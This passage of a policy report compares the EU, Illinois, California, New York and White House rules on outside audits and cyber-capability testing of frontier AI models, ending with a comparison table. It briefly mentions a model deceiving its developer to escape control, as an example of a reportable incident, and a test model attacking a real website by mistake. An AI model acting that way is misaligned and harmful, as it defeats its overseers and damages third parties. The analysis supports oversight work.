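A developer could hardly use the first exception for a model that sets new records on cyber tests. The second is easier to interpret loosely because the developer runs the search itself, although it has to justify the result to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The European think tank interface had argued for a stricter rule that would exempt developers only after a failed four-week search and require evaluators to be officially accredited.

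Evaluators must get "adequate" access, including, "as appropriate", access to the model's internal states, its reasoning traces and the version with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, a computing budget that allows reruns, and engineering help to find bugs and refusals that lower scores. With this support, evaluators could avoid many of the false negatives described earlier. But "adequate" and "as appropriate" leave much to the developer's judgment, and the developer may weigh access against security. The access levels set out earlier were partly an attempt to define these terms more precisely.

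The code protects evaluators' independence in testing and publication more strongly than their financial independence. Its qualifications for evaluators cover expertise, information security and a promise of confidentiality, but not fees or ownership. It forbids developers to store or analyse an evaluator's test runs without permission, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's caveat that it can't always avoid keeping this material before a release.

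Once a model is on the market, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, or delay publication for more than 30 business days except in unusual cases. This is much better than a contract that requires the developer's written approval to publish. Before release, though, the code lets existing confidentiality obligations limit the sharing of evaluators' reports, so a restrictive contract may still determine what the public sees.

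The code requires evaluations to be reproducible. In its report to the AI Office, the developer must explain how it ran and scored each relevant evaluation and how it elicited the model's capabilities. The report must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. The AI Office should therefore receive much of what was missing from the cyber section of OpenAI's Astra card, but that doesn't help an outside team that wants to rerun a test.

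Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Having the Commission pick the expert would avoid one of the main problems in the Gujarat audits, where the factory picked its own auditor. The Commission could also run the same test on rival companies' models. But it would need enough staff. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people when they published the chapter in 2025, and warned that the unit's staff were always working to urgent deadlines.

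Outsiders can also use the code to judge companies, whether or not those companies signed it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares outside testing at eight developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, with the code's requirements.

### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, includes an audit requirement. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the California and New York laws that SB 315 otherwise resembles have no equivalent requirement. It applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later.

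The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit of compliance but does not require anyone to measure how well a model can hack, although the Washington Examiner's headline *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* suggests that auditors will test the models. The auditor checks whether the developer has published a safety framework, followed it, reviewed it every year and issued the required report with each new model.

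The law covers outside cyber tests only to the extent that the developer has promised them. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't set a minimum. Suppose the developer of one model, Alder, promises to seek outside views "where appropriate" and commissions no tests. The developer of another model, Birch, promises three outside cyber tests of each model and completes only two. The auditor could well find that Alder's developer complied and that Birch's fell short, although outsiders know far more about Birch.

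Another provision of the law, which may do more to keep developers' cyber claims accurate, forbids materially false or misleading statements about *catastrophic risk*. This includes the risk of a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A developer that knowingly understated such a risk in its system card could face a penalty. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt, so a developer that had only tested badly might avoid a penalty.

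The independence rules address the most blatant conflicts of interest. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can switch to another the next year. There is no central fund, random assignment, rotation or repeat check, so the Gujarat results give little reason to think these rules alone would remove the bias.

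The auditor is entitled to all the material it reasonably needs, without redactions. The developer may require the auditor to read it on the premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. Such limits make sense for files about unpatched flaws, but an auditor without notes will find it hard to defend a critical finding that the developer disputes.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The report must name the people involved, disclose their conflicts of interest and describe the method. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, even from the state's copy, if it explains why. Outsiders will therefore learn more about the auditor than they now do about most cyber evaluators, but they may learn little about the evidence.

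The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so bad publicity may be the stronger incentive.

The law would probably not have required anyone to disclose the failures in test environments in the summer of 2026. Developers must report a *critical safety incident* within 72 hours, but most qualifying types of incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its own developer to escape control in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A model that attacks a real website because the site has the same name as a fictional one doesn't fit that description.

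Illinois will let developers comply by following federal rules that are at least as demanding, so a federal law could eventually govern the audits. DLA Piper (2026) reports that two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a discussion draft under which the government would license the organisations that audit large developers. Virginia has asked its officials to study a similar system.

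### California and New York

California has passed two laws about AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one. The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote SB 813, says the law establishes independent evaluations but also calls it a voluntary framework. The text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that no company has to hire an evaluator or undergo an audit to operate in the state.

The law instead creates an official designation, *independent verification organisation*, for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. A state agency must set the criteria for the designation and the procedures for revoking it by 1 January 2028. Designated firms may accept a normal market fee from the company they assess, as long as it doesn't depend on the results, and must report each year on changes to their funding that bear on their independence. In deciding whether to suspend a firm,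 the agency must consider conflicts of interest, as well as poor record-keeping and lapses in cybersecurity, both of which seem worth including given Irregular's misconfigured tests.

Under SB 813, the agency should align its criteria with existing audit standards, where practicable, to promote "consistency, comparability, and reliability". This concerns how auditors work. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, so two firms could meet the same criteria with quite different cyber tests. An earlier version of the bill would have set up a commission to write minimum and advanced standards for assessing models, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. That might have led to common tests, but the final law has no such commission.

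A developer might still hire a designated firm for legal protection. If someone sues over harm from a model, a court can consider that the developer had an audit under these standards, though the audit doesn't settle the case.

AB 1405 regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California must first register with the state, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors can't take on an audit if a financial or business relationship would likely impair their objectivity, and they can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards, much like the cooling-off period that Brundage and colleagues recommend, but the final version dropped this ban.

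AB 1405 may not cover cyber capability tests. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. If the same definition applies under AB 1405, an auditor who checks whether OpenAI followed its framework would have to register, but a firm that only measures how many exploits a model can write probably wouldn't.

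New York's law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) states that the act doesn't require independent audits. California's main law on frontier models doesn't require them either.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

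On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is largely self-policing, as the headline of the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) suggests. All four developers whose models Irregular has tested signed it, so it has wider support among them than the EU code. But it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that chose a lenient auditor, or none, would face only political pressure.

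Anthropic and OpenAI had already made a more specific promise. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for evaluators from outside organisations to work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to admitting them. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. It is unclear how far either company has carried out its pledge.

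An embedded evaluator could confirm a developer's findings, which rarely happens in cyber testing. An evaluator inside OpenAI during the tests of Astra could have seen the records needed to check the company's verdict, and watched it decide what "many" hardened systems meant. An outsider could not get this information by running a separate set of tasks, however good.

An embedded evaluator is less independent because they rely on the developer for access to both its building and its model, and may come to see its staff as colleagues. The pledges will be worth much more if the evaluator's own organisation chooses whom to send, keeps its own notes and can publish without the developer's approval. If the developer controls all of this, the evaluator will be well informed but unable to share what they learn.

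### What developers' own frameworks promise

Illinois will require large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the commitments in those frameworks matter. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. On the criterion about third parties replicating a developer's evaluations, OpenAI's framework scored 25%.

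These scores measure written commitments, so a company can do better or worse in practice. OpenAI commissions more outside cyber testing than its score of 25% might suggest, but it could stop without breaking a clear promise. The ratings also involve judgement, and some are out of date. Anthropic, for instance, rewrote its framework in February 2026.

The low scores don't seem to come from impossible criteria, since a company that matched the best commitment any of its peers had made on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, and that seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. They also found that some revisions had weakened earlier commitments without a clear explanation.

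Vague frameworks are a problem for a law like Illinois's, because an auditor can't easily find that a company has broken a promise to "consider" something. The law may encourage vagueness, since each precise commitment is one more that an auditor could find broken. But the auditor can still describe the developer's controls in detail, and readers could draw their own conclusions if a report found that a developer had fully complied with a framework that required very little.

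### How much assurance an audit gives

An audit can range from a week of testing a chatbot to a long investigation of the whole company. Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) to show how much confidence a finding deserves. These are separate from the access levels described earlier, which cover what the evaluator can see and do.

At AAL-1, which the paper calls the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public material, relies less on the company's word and looks at risks across the company. AAL-3 goes further on all three, and at AAL-4 the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and, soon, AAL-2 for the leading developers. According to the paper, nobody can yet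 carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

Irregular's published work on Astra would reach AAL-1 at most, because Irregular tested one model and did not examine OpenAI's own evidence. An Illinois audit would cover the whole company, as an AAL-2 assessment does, but could be favourable without any new model testing. A developer could therefore undergo both kinds of review and still have its most important cyber claim left unchecked.

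Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. An annual audit alone is too slow for this. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and by 1 December AISI was publishing results for the model's successor. The paper suggests combining regular deep reviews with extra reviews after a release or serious incident, and automated monitoring in between.

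### Arguments over compulsory audits

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, accepts that outside assessors can usefully check developers' methods and findings. Much of the disagreement is about whether outside evaluation should be compulsory. The main argument for requiring it is that a developer with something to hide can otherwise turn evaluators away. Brundage and colleagues add that publishing more information can't replace an audit, because some of the evidence has to stay confidential and takes expertise to interpret. A rule for every large developer would also keep a company from losing time to its rivals when it agrees to a thorough test.

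Cost is the weakest objection for companies of this size. Fifty attempts at AISI's Zero Energy range with GPT-6.2 Astra would cost roughly $8,400 in model use, based on the median run. Experts' time and the months spent building a range cost far more, but still little compared with revenue of $500 million. Cost would be a stronger objection if a law covered smaller developers. The EU code's drafters warned that hundreds of models could pass the AI Act's computing threshold within a few years, although they had written the chapter for 5 to 15 companies.

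The shortage of qualified evaluators is harder to answer. If every large developer needs one each year, demand could go to inexperienced firms, or to a single good one whose mistakes then affect everybody, as happened with Irregular. interface replies that a firm requirement would give new evaluators the certainty they need to enter the market. That is probably right in the long run, and the start date in Illinois leaves some time. But Illinois has no exception for a developer that can't find a competent auditor, and California's register may open as much as a year after the first Illinois audits begin. The EU excuses a developer that has genuinely searched for an evaluator and found none, but makes it account for the missing test. That approach seems better suited to a young field.

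Opponents can also point to the security risks of wider access and to the incidents of 2026. This objection is fairly easy to answer for a compliance audit, because the auditor can read documents on the developer's premises without using the model. A capability test requires access to the model, so a law that required such tests should also set security standards for the testers.

The last worry is that a law could require tests that soon become outdated. If a legislature had required ExploitBench in early 2026, developers would soon have been submitting perfect scores, which could not distinguish between them. Lawmakers have avoided this by using general terms. The EU code calls for "state-of-the-art" evaluations, and Illinois refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", though such standards barely exist for frontier AI. These terms can still apply as tests change, but they also let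 each developer or auditor choose a different test.

### No common test

None of these instruments requires developers to use a common test. The EU code comes closest to addressing this. Its signatories recognise the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and must report how scores compare across versions of their own model, but they don't have to make their scores comparable with other developers'. Illinois requires some summaries to be machine-readable, which will make developers' results easier to collect but no more comparable.

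A law could require a common test without naming a specific one, by having a trusted body of the kind described earlier choose new tasks each year and run them on every large developer's model. In Europe, the Commission could use its power to evaluate models for something like this.

| Instrument | What it requires | Whom it binds | From when | Independence | Reproducibility | Comparability between developers |
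|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Outside tests for major risks before release, with two exceptions | Developers that sign | August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 | Partly: protects testing and some publication | Partly: detailed reports go to the AI Office | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual outside audit of compliance | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | January 2028 | Partly: no shared financial interests, but the developer chooses and pays | No | No |
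| California SB 813 | Criteria for designated evaluators, whom nobody has to hire | The state agency, and evaluators that apply | January 2027; criteria due by January 2028 | Partly, for designated evaluators | No | No: aims at consistent audits |
| California AB 1405 | Registration and rules of conduct | Auditors that conduct covered audits | January 2029 | Partly | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | No independent audit | Frontier developers | January 2027 | No | No | No |
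| White House accord | An external auditor, internal controls and a board committee | Six companies, without legal force | September 2026 | Not guaranteed | No | No |
| Embedded-evaluator pledges | Outside evaluators inside the company | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own promise | Pledged in September 2026 | Depends on the terms | Could help, if evaluators can see and rerun internal tests | No |
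| Developers' safety frameworks | Whatever each company promises, often vaguely | The company itself; in Illinois, by law from 2028 | Varies | Rarely | Rarely: OpenAI scored 25% on third-party replication | No |
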